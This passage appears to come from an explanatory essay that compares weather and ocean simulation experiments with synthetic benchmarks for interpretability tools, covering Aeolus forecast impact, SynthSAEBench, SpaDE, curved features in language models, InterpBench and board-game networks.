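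Other OSSEs produced similar results. Atlas and colleagues describe an earlier one in which an idealised wind laser extended forecasts by 3 to 6 hours in the northern hemisphere and 12 to 18 hours in the southern.

After launch, the satellite's data was much noisier than planned. In *ADM-Aeolus Impact Assessment*, Tan (2008) had expected 90 percent of the winds measured from air molecules to be accurate to within 2 metres per second. In *The NWP impact of Aeolus Level-2B winds at ECMWF*, Rennie and Isaksen (2024) estimated the typical random error of such winds in clear air at 4 to 7.5 metres per second, which is roughly 4 to 14 times the variance. *The impact of Aeolus wind retrievals on ECMWF global weather forecasts* also describes a large systematic error that changed with the instrument's temperature, until researchers used forecasts to help correct it. The 2006 simulation had assumed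 unbiased errors of known size.

Aeolus improved forecasts anyway, and ECMWF used its data from January 2020 until the mission ended in April 2023. Martin and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in the German weather service's model in *Impact of assimilating Aeolus observations in the global model ICON*. Measured against ERA5, errors in forecasts up to five days ahead fell by 2 to 4 percent on global average, and by 5 to 8 percent in the tropics near the top of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Short-range errors measured against balloons and other conventional observations fell by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent in the northern hemisphere and by up to 1.6 percent elsewhere. Percentage reductions tend to be smaller when forecasts are compared with observations, because the measured error includes the observations' own errors, which Aeolus can't reduce.

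The predictions were right about where the satellite would help. Tan and colleagues had expected the largest benefit in the tropics, and Martin and colleagues found large improvements there and in the southern hemisphere, with smaller ones in the north. Meteorological Technology International reported that, in ECMWF's tests, the impact in the tropics and the south was also comparable to that of some other major observing systems. The 2006 simulation showed little benefit near the surface, where scatterometers already measure the wind over the sea. Zuo and Hasager (2023) compared real forecasts with ocean buoy measurements and likewise found that Aeolus had a limited effect on surface winds in the tropics.

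The size of the predicted gain is harder to check, because the simulation gave it in days and the real experiments gave percentages, but a rough conversion is possible. If wind errors double every two and a half days, a gain of 0.25 days corresponds to an error about 7 percent lower. Errors grow more slowly late in a forecast, and if they double every five days, the figure is about 3 percent. The measured global average of 2 to 4 percent is at the low end of this range, and the north did somewhat worse than the average. The simulation probably overestimated the gain somewhat, but not by a huge amount.

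Even this comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the simulation, because the real satellite had larger errors than the simulated one and joined a different network with a different forecasting system. These differences could have hidden faults in the simulation or made it look worse than it was. To separate their effects from the simulation's quality, researchers would need to repeat the simulation with Aeolus's actual errors and the 2020 network, then compare the result with the OSEs.

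### Standing criticisms and the replies

Privé's slides list the usual objections to OSSEs, the first being that the results apply only inside the simulation. The reply is that researchers can compare a new instrument with existing ones in the same simulation instead of relying on absolute numbers. This helps if the simulation distorts the results for the new and existing instruments by similar amounts. With real data from the Gulf, withholding the aircraft profiles raised the temperature error three times as much as withholding the two altimeters. The simulation gave the same order but a ratio of four. The satellite and the float in the two-temperature ocean show that a simulation can also get the order wrong.

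Another objection is that both the observing network and the forecasting system will have changed by the time an instrument flies. When Tan and colleagues made their prediction, they expected Aeolus to launch in September 2008, but it launched ten years later. The 2006 simulation used the balloon network of 1993, which provided twice as many wind profiles as the network of 1999. Stoffelen and colleagues argued that in the northern hemisphere these extra balloons roughly made up for satellite data missing from their simulation, but they had no experiment to confirm this informed guess. Planners can repeat a simulation as the network changes, but they have to decide before they know what the future network will be.

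Privé also warns against studies that leave out much of the existing data, because a new instrument looks more useful when there are few other observations. The Aeolus simulation, for example, had no satellite temperature soundings, on which forecasts for the southern hemisphere depend heavily. The simulated lidar reduced the error in the analysed wind at about 5.5 km by 8 percent in the northern hemisphere and 32 percent in the southern. Stoffelen and colleagues recognised the problem and did not treat the southern and tropical results as realistic.

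Many studies never compare their simulation with a real experiment. Researchers could often do so, since anyone with real data and a working assimilation system can withhold an existing instrument's data. Halliwell and colleagues reviewed ocean OSSEs for their 2014 paper and knew of none that had followed all the procedures established for the atmosphere. One used different models for the truth and the test but did not check its results against an OSE, and at least two others used the same model for both.

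## What synthetic activations share with the tools tested on them

In the Gulf of Mexico study, Yu and colleagues described both ocean models in enough detail for a reader to list what the truth and the test had in common. A similar list for synthetic activations must start with the generator, the formula that produces them. Any of its ingredients may also be an assumption of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) under test.

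### Early toy data

An early example is *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture. They picked 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, one for each feature. To make each sample, they selected about five features, gave each a random strength between 0 and 1, and added up the scaled directions. Some features were more common than others. The researchers also wanted the features to be correlated, but they drew one correlated set of probabilities at the start and used it for every sample. Two features could therefore both be common, but the presence of one in a sample gave no information about whether the other was present.

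They trained SAEs on the samples and scored them by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true direction, they found the highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction, then averaged these values. The SAEs recovered the features almost completely across a wide range of sparsity penalties, and with one to eight times as many latents as features. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well while learning the wrong directions.

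The results looked different on a small language model. The researchers did not know its true features, so they compared SAEs of different sizes, since two SAEs that both find the true features should agree. The SAEs agreed on the toy data, but on the real activations their average similarity never exceeded about 0.4. Conjecture listed several possible reasons, including background noise, more features than in the toy data, and features that spread over a range of directions instead of having one each. Sharkey later strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

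### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the weighted sum but make most of the rest of the setup more elaborate. They first pick 16,384 random feature directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions and adjust them slightly to reduce their overlap. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is still about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a language model the size of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

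Each activation then takes four steps:

1. **Choose which features are present.** For each feature, the generator draws a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is present if the number exceeds the threshold τ = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where p is how often the feature should appear and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For p = 0.025, the threshold is 1.96. The most common feature has a p of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005. The draws are correlated, so some features appear together more often than chance would predict. These correlations are weak, typically around 0.05 in size with the benchmark's settings.
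2. **Give each one a strength.** The strengths also come from bell curves, with means between 4 and 5, and the generator replaces any negative value with zero.
3. **Apply the hierarchy.** Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. In each tree, one general feature has four children, each child has four of its own, and so on for three levels. A child can be present only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" requires "dog". At most one child of the same parent can be present at a time, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
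4. **Add everything up.** The activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant offset.

The third step removes features, so the generator compensates by drawing children more often in the first step. If a parent appears in 20 percent of samples and its child should appear in 5 percent, the generator draws the child with probability 0.25, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. It also corrects approximately for children removed in favor of a sibling. Activations contain 34 features on average, and the generator adds no noise.

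### Scoring the decoder and the encoder

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) scores the decoder. It pairs latents one-to-one with features, choosing the pairs that maximize total absolute cosine similarity, and averages that similarity over the pairs.

The one-to-one rule makes MCC stricter than MMCS. Suppose two features are at right angles, one latent points halfway between them, with a similarity of 0.71 to each, and a second latent is at right angles to both. MMCS is 0.71, because both features can be matched to the first latent. MCC is 0.35, because one feature has to be matched to the second. MCC is more lenient, however, when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. An SAE with 4,096 latents forms only 4,096 pairs, so the other 12,288 features in SynthSAEBench don't lower its score.

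The F1 score measures whether the encoder activates a latent at the right times. Each latent counts as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's activations in which the feature was present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent caught. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature appears in 100 samples and its latent is active in 110, including 90 of those 100, precision is 0.82, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.86. The benchmark averages F1 over latents, so an SAE could in principle score higher if many of its latents detected the same easy feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report how many latents track different features.

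They score reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always outputting the average activation scores 0.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. Two of them had opposite strengths.

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation from its first 128 latents alone, and also from the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. This encourages it to put common, general features first. The Matryoshka SAE had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but its reconstructions were poor.

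A Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time, finding the one that best matches the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the search on what remains. It had the highest explained variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 with the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions the features overlap more, and most designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better but recovered the features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions. After each subtraction, some wrong latent usually happens to fit part of the remainder.

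Supervised probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on labelled examples, reached an average F1 of 0.974, with one probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The best SAE reached 0.88, although the comparison is not exact because the SAE average is over latents rather than features. Still, the probe results show that the activations contain enough information for a linear detector to do better than any of the SAEs did.

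A rough calculation suggests why detecting a feature is hard even with the right directions. Suppose a latent measures how far the activation extends along its feature's direction. About 33 other features are also present, each with a strength of about 4.5 and a typical cosine similarity of 0.036 to that direction. Together they add a random error of about √33 × 4.5 × 0.036 ≈ 0.9. If the latent becomes active at 2.5, this error alone will activate it in about 0.4 percent of samples. That hardly matters for a common feature, but for one that appears in 0.1 percent of samples, most of the latent's activations would be false alarms. A higher threshold would prevent some false alarms but miss more real appearances. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed a similar trade-off, in which SAEs with more active latents had higher recall and lower precision.

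### Which assumptions are shared

| Ingredient of the data | Does the SAE assume it? |
|---|---|
| Each feature has one fixed direction | Yes, each latent has one fixed direction in the decoder |
| Features add up, with a constant offset | Yes, the decoder uses the same formula |
| Strengths are never negative | Yes for most designs, which set negative latents to zero |
| Few features are present at once | Yes, through a penalty or a limit on active latents |
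| There are 16,384 features | No, the SAE has 4,096 latents |
| Some features tend to appear together | No |
| Features form a hierarchy, and siblings exclude each other | No, although the Matryoshka design favours general features |

The first four rows matter most because they concern the form of the data. With enough latents and the right weights, an SAE's decoder could reproduce every activation exactly. This corresponds to zero model error in an identical-twin experiment, except that an SAE still has to learn its directions, while an ocean model already has its equations.

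The smaller dictionary works like a coarser grid. An ocean model with 8 km cells can't represent an eddy 4 km wide, and an SAE with 4,096 latents can't give 16,384 features one latent each. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that SAEs of this size learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. The rest still contribute to the activations, and some of them tend to appear together with features the SAE represents, so their effect is not just random noise. Training leads a latent to mix in some of the features that often appear with its main one, because this reduces the reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the smaller size on the grounds that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of true features.

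SynthSAEBench is closest to what oceanographers call a fraternal twin, because the generator and the SAE have the same form but different settings. Other synthetic tests are closer to identical twins. Conjecture's standard toy experiment had as many latents as features. The introductory example in *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, from the documentation for SAELens, the software that includes SynthSAEBench, is closer still. It has 16 features, 16 latents and a space of 32 dimensions, so the features need not overlap.

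Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also gave their SAEs favourable settings. They generated 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which is like giving a weather method the correct error statistics. When all features were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps the k largest latents on every input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. When feature frequencies varied realistically, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent. Sharing the data's form and having the right settings were not enough for most designs to succeed.

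#### Does the generator favour one design?

The Matryoshka SAE might have done well on SynthSAEBench partly because its design matches the data. Its nested groups of latents favour general features, and the generator's family trees put the more common features above the rarer ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka still led in most variants of the benchmark, including one with deeper trees. But none of their variants removed the trees, which would test this explanation directly. In one variant, where each feature's strength varied greatly, the standard SAE with an ordinary penalty had the best MCC.

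Matryoshka did badly on Korznikov and colleagues' independent features, which have no hierarchy, and again when they ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench itself. Only the first result fits the explanation. On SynthSAEBench, with 20 active latents, Matryoshka had an MMCS of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. (BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.) In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, which left out plain TopK, Matryoshka beat both BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

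The two studies used different scores and training settings. Korznikov and colleagues define MMCS over every feature, including the rare ones, which a design that favours general features may neglect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also modified Matryoshka's training so that fewer latents went unused. Neither study isolates the effect of the hierarchy, so the reversal doesn't establish whether the generator favours Matryoshka. It does show that even with the same simulated truth, the ranking depends on how researchers train and score the SAEs.

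### Every encoder implies a geometry

The table of shared assumptions treats SAEs as nearly interchangeable because their decoders all use the same formula. But their encoders differ, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each type of encoder can isolate only concepts arranged in a certain way in activation space.

Their argument concerns a latent's receptive field, the set of activations for which the latent is active. In a standard or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active if a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can detect a concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others.

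A TopK latent is active if its value is among the k highest, so its receptive field depends on the other latents too. Hindupur and colleagues show that these fields are unions of wedges that extend from the centre, which suits concepts that lie in different directions. But TopK activates the same number of latents on every input, so using it also assumes that all concepts are equally complex.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first assumption on two-dimensional data. They placed six clusters of points, each standing for a concept, around a centre at intervals of 60 degrees, alternately at distances of 1 and 3. A straight line can separate any one outer cluster from the rest. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so any line that cuts off an inner cluster also cuts off at least one outer cluster. The standard and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 of 1 for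 an outer cluster, but none did better than about 0.5 for an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

A second experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with the points of each cluster varying in a different number of dimensions, from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in which that cluster varied. The standard and JumpReLU SAEs adapted by activating more latents for the more complex clusters.

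In the summary *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues write that if a concept doesn't fit the encoder's geometry, a latent "will never activate for it". This is a stronger claim than the six-cluster experiment supports, because latents did activate for the inner clusters, but also for their neighbours. A researcher would see a confusing mixture of responses rather than no response.

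#### SpaDE and its home advantage

Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two limitations. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype. It multiplies these distances by −λ, where λ is a learned positive number, and applies sparsemax, which replaces the results with the closest set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Suppose λ is 1 and three prototypes are at squared distances of 1, 1.6 and 4. Sparsemax turns −1, −1.6 and −4 into 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the two nearest latents are active and the third is not. The number of active latents can vary between inputs, and each receptive field is a region around a prototype.

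SpaDE had latents with a perfect F1 for both inner and outer clusters. It also did best in two more realistic tests. The first used activations from a small transformer that Hindupur and colleagues had trained on an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. The second used activations from the image model DINOv2, with ten classes of pictures as the concepts. SpaDE had perfect latents for a few of these classes, including French horns and petrol pumps.

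The cluster results deserve the same suspicion as any other test in which the tool and the data share a model. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and the test data are compact clusters spaced apart, with each point in exactly one cluster. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge both the distance assumption and their focus on mutually exclusive concepts. The tests on trained networks are better evidence because nobody arranged those activations to suit SpaDE, but the labels still put each input into a single class.

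SpaDE would probably do poorly on SynthSAEBench. Two activations that share one feature usually differ in the 33 or so others. The shared feature reduces the expected squared distance between them by only about 3 percent, so the activations that contain it don't form a compact cluster. The standard SAE, by contrast, suits features that add together, which supervised linear probes can detect almost perfectly in SynthSAEBench, but it fails on the inner clusters. A researcher's choice of generator can therefore largely determine which method does best.

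### A feature in the shape of a circle

In both kinds of synthetic data, a feature is either present or absent, though its strength may vary when it is present. Some quantities don't fit this description. The time of day, for example, repeats every 24 hours, so a natural way to represent it is as a position on a circle.

Suppose a network does this with a circle of radius 1, and all times are equally likely. An SAE devotes eight latents to the circle, with directions 45 degrees apart, and activates only the nearest one. If the angle between the true position and that direction is δ, the best strength for the latent is cos δ, and the squared error is sin² δ. The variance of the positions is 1, so the explained variance is the average of 1 − sin² δ, or cos² δ. The angle is never more than 22.5 degrees, which is π/8, so the result is

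average of cos² δ for δ between −π/8 and π/8 = 1/2 + sin(π/4) / (π/2) ≈ 0.95

With four latents the figure would be 0.82, and with sixteen 0.99. By the usual standards, 0.95 is an excellent reconstruction, but none of the eight latents represents the time of day as a whole. Each detects a three-hour period. A researcher who examined them one by one might reasonably label them "early morning" or "late evening", but the labels would omit that the periods form a cycle. The network could use that cycle to work out the time six hours later by making a quarter turn.

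If two latents can be active at once, the SAE can reconstruct the circle perfectly in more than one way. Four latents at right angles are enough, because they work like the axes of a graph. Eight latents also work if the SAE combines the two nearest to each point. The usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths, averages 1.27 with four latents and 1.05 with eight. If the SAE has latents to spare, the penalty therefore favors cutting the circle into ever smaller pieces, even though four latents already describe it completely.

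MCC can't score any of these answers, because it compares each latent with a feature's true direction and the circle doesn't have one. The metric relies on the same assumption as the benchmark's generator and the SAE, that each feature has a direction. A researcher who added circles to the data would therefore have to change the metric too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to extend the benchmark to such features but expect that evaluating SAEs on them will be difficult.

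### Evidence for curved features in language models

How much this matters depends on whether real networks contain such features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with dates, for instance to find which day comes a given number of days after another.

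Unlike the time of day, the days of the week have only seven values, so an SAE with one latent per day could reconstruct all seven points exactly, and each latent would have a correct and simple label. The SAE's description would leave out only the order of the days. The evidence about calculation is important because, if the model never used that order, the circle would not matter and seven separate features would be a perfectly good account.

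Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for more examples in Llama 3.1 8B. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a curved surface.) They wrote sentence templates in which only one thing varied, such as a day, a year, a temperature or a colour, and examined the resulting activations. The days again formed a cycle, and the colours formed a bowl-shaped surface. To test whether the model uses these shapes, they moved activations gradually between points, such as from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and found that the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. They say it is still an open problem whether real representations are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

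They then tested SAEs on synthetic data with known shapes. They used six versions each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, doughnut-shaped surfaces and spirals. Each sample was the sum of points from a few of these 48 shapes. For an SAE, these data are much closer to a nonidentical twin than SynthSAEBench is, because each feature no longer has a single direction. The data still match one of the SAE's assumptions, that features add up.

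Ideally, a small, fixed group of latents would describe a whole shape, like the four latents at right angles in the circle example. TopK SAEs came closest when they kept about four latents active. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes had to share latents, and when more were active, many redundant latents responded to the same part of a shape. This pattern would be easy to miss on a real model, where nobody knows the best number in advance.

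Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama's activations and kept only those that explained at least 85 percent of the variance. The SAEs needed many more latents to describe a shape than the shape has dimensions, and each latent covered a small region that overlapped with others. To represent the year, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, and others that indicated the decade. The SAEs captured all the information about the shape, but spread it over so many latents that a researcher who studied them one at a time would not see it.

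Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why SAEs often learn different latents each time they are trained. There are many equally good ways to divide a circle into eight pieces, and each training run may produce a different one. If so, low agreement between SAEs, like the 0.4 that Conjecture measured, could mean that the network has features of a kind the toy data lacked, as Conjecture had suggested, and not that the SAEs trained badly. But the undertraining that Sharkey suspected would also produce low agreement, so the measurement doesn't show which explanation is right.

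The best-known example of a circle is in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B using 6,720 prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Such prompts can help distinguish a ring from a set of separate directions. Suppose the two days are Monday and Thursday, which are almost opposite each other on a ring of seven. If the model represents an uncertain day as a position on the ring, the activation should lie near Tuesday and Wednesday. If it adds half of Monday to half of Thursday, the activation should lie 22 percent of the ring's radius from the centre. In that case the days would be better described as spokes. An SAE with one latent per spoke would then represent them correctly, and the assumption of one direction per feature would hold for a case that researchers often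 cite against it.

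## Trained networks with partly known structure

Researchers who write a formula for activations have to decide what form the features take, such as single directions, clusters or circles. They can avoid that choice by taking activations from a trained network. Their knowledge of the right answer then comes from elsewhere, such as a program they trained the network to follow, the rules of a game, or an earlier study of the same network. Such a test shares fewer assumptions with the tool, as in a nonidentical twin experiment. But researchers who train a network to give certain answers don't automatically know how it arrives at them, whereas an oceanographer running a nonidentical twin experiment knows every value in the simulated ocean.

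### Compiling a program into a network

These tests use transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and usually an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Many interpretability tools look for a circuit, the set of heads, MLPs and connections that carries out a particular task.

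*Tracr* (2023) describes a way to build a transformer with a known circuit. A researcher writes a program in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer, and Tracr converts it into weights without training. For example, a program that computes what fraction of the letters so far are x might become an MLP that marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, followed by an attention head that averages the marks.

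The compiled networks look very different from trained ones. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the compiled networks' weights and activations are zero and that these networks have no superposition. The researchers therefore train new networks to have the same circuits as the compiled ones.

Their training method uses interchange interventions, which run the network on one input but replace one component's activation with its value on a second input. Suppose the letter-counting program's first input is "xxaa" and its second is "xxxa". Replacing the marks from the first input with those from the second changes the program's final answer from 0.5 to 0.75. Training penalises the network if the same replacement in the matching component gives a different answer.

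With this penalty alone, components outside the circuit can still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components with the values 3x + 2, x and −x. Its answers are always correct, and replacing the value of the first component has exactly the right effect. But replacing the value of just one of the other two also changes the output, because they no longer cancel. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which applies if replacing the activation of a component outside the circuit changes the answer. They call this method strict interchange intervention training.

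Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 small networks. The circuits in 85 of them come from Tracr programs, and the other has a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2. The team ran its main comparison on 16 networks, which it had trained until both kinds of intervention gave the right answer every time on held-out data.

### Which tools found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods. ACDC tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. EAP-IG refines this estimate by combining gradients from several points. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, and a variant does the same for connections.

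ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, and ACDC was significantly better than every other method. Plain EAP did poorly. In an earlier comparison, which used circuits that researchers had found by hand, there was no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but on InterpBench ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

Some of ACDC's lead may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfection. This would handicap subnetwork probing and EAP, which rely on gradients, but not ACDC. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well. ACDC may also have benefited because it finds a circuit by intervening on activations, and the training defined the true circuit by interventions.

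Which components appear to matter depends on the intervention. If researchers replace an activation with its average over many inputs, only components in the circuit matter, as intended. If they set the activation to zero instead, some components outside the circuit matter too. In one of the 16 networks, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the answer on 75 percent of inputs.

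The strict penalty allows this because it permits a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant. In the 3x + 2 example, such a component might always output 2. Replacing that output with its value on another input, or with its average, has no effect, but setting it to zero changes the answer to 3x. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may be "not entirely true", but reply that researchers widely consider zeroing activations unreliable.

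The training also doesn't determine how a component represents its variable. The letter-counting network has to mark each x in the right MLP, but it can use any pattern of activation that the next head can read. InterpBench therefore provides ground truth for tools that find circuits, but not for tools that find directions, such as SAEs. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs, because each network performs only one task and has too few features. They suggest that future versions could specify parts of the activation space as well as whole components.

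#### Is a small network the easy case?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results on such small networks may not carry over to large ones. But they argue that InterpBench still provides a "worst-case analysis", because a tool that fails on it won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model.

Later results cast doubt on this. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same kind and tested circuit-finding methods on it and on four real language models. One method measures each connection's effect exactly, by replacing activations, instead of estimating it from gradients. It was the best method on GPT-2, but on the constructed network it scored 0.28 for ranking true connections above false ones, lower than the 0.44 for random circuits.

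The two scores measure different things. Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so Mueller and colleagues scored how closely the circuit alone reproduced that model's behaviour. They also ran this method on fewer examples because it is slow, and it did badly on Qwen-2.5, another real model. Even so, a method can apparently fail on a small constructed network and still be useful on a larger one.

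Researchers continue to use InterpBench because they have few alternatives. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports no known established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. It also found that InterpBench had too few networks to train a method that learns to find circuits, so it added more. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three methods on 16 of the networks and found that 72 to 81 percent of their errors were missed connections rather than false ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench by labeling the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits, to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does.

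### Networks that learned board games

Games give researchers a known truth to test against without anyone having to design a network's circuit. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two transformers from earlier work. Li and colleagues had trained one to predict the next move in 20 million random games of Othello, and Karvonen had trained the other to do the same in 16 million human games of chess. Both networks received only lists of moves, but the moves determine the board exactly, so researchers know what is on every square at every point in the game.

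There is good evidence that the networks track the board. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, and linear probes recover the positions of the pieces from both networks almost perfectly.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. They listed yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", with 768 for chess (64 squares and 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello. They then computed two scores:

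- **Coverage.** For each property, they find the latent that detects it best and take its F1 score. Coverage is the average over all properties.
- **Board reconstruction.** They find latents that almost never give a false alarm for a property, with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games. They then use these latents to fill in the board on another 1,000 games, and compute the F1 score of the result.

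The table shows the best results. As a control, they also trained SAEs on a network with random weights.

| Score | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs contain most of the information about the board, but few of their latents correspond to a single square. Suppose a latent is active exactly when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and a third of the positions with a knight on f3 also have the pawn. As a detector of the knight, the latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so its F1 score is 0.5. A few such latents could together detect the knight nearly every time, which would give high reconstruction and low coverage.

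Low coverage could therefore mean that the SAE has broken up the network's true features, or that the network itself represents combinations of pieces. Linear probes can find each piece, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a probe could also find a piece by adding up common configurations stored in the network.

Still, SAEs with 8,192 latents did better than SAEs with 4,096 on coverage and reconstruction, even though the two sizes did about equally well on the usual proxy metrics.

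#### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nobody designed these networks to suit an SAE, so the test has much less in common with the tool than SynthSAEBench does. The main overlap is that the properties are yes-or-no, which suits latents that are either active or inactive. A bigger problem is that the researchers chose which properties to list.

In Othello, the natural list of features, which describes each disc as black or white, can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually track whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which agrees with earlier work by Nanda and colleagues. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is the product m × t, with 1 for black. If the network represents m and t along two directions, no weighted sum of those directions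 gives this product. A tester who checked only for black and white would therefore give a low score to an SAE that had found exactly the features the network uses.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using only activations from just before white's move, when the two descriptions match. They had to know about the mismatch to do this, and there could be other mismatches that nobody has noticed. They acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions and may miss important features, but argue that the scores are still more objective than earlier methods. Researchers still use the Othello network. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, is about detecting rule violations in it.

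### A supervised yardstick for a language task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies a language model, GPT-2 Small, rather than a board-game network. It uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier identified 26 attention heads involved in this task and found that the circuit depends on three attributes of the sentence: the name to predict (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

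Makelov and colleagues used these attributes to build a dictionary of directions with supervision. To get the vector for "the name to predict is Mary", they average the activations over all sentences where this is true and subtract the average over all sentences. They then approximate any activation as

a ≈ overall average + u(name to predict) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

Researchers can edit an activation by subtracting the vector for Mary and adding the vector for John. If the vectors are right, the model should then behave as if the sentence had contained John instead of Mary. The supervised dictionary performed well on this test and others, so Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs against it. For an SAE, they made a comparable edit by removing one latent and adding another.

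Among SAEs trained on sentences from the task itself, standard SAEs did markedly worse than the yardstick, while TopK SAEs and gated SAEs (a design that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly) came close to it. Standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text did even worse.

Makelov and colleagues also used the yardstick to find a weakness that reconstruction scores would not reveal. In one head, the name to predict and the repeated name affected the model's answer about equally. But SAEs found latents for up to 85 percent of the names to predict and at most 10 percent of the repeated names, counting a name as found if a latent had an F1 score of at least 0.5. The vectors for the names to predict were slightly longer. When the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names, so SAEs seem to neglect features with shorter vectors.

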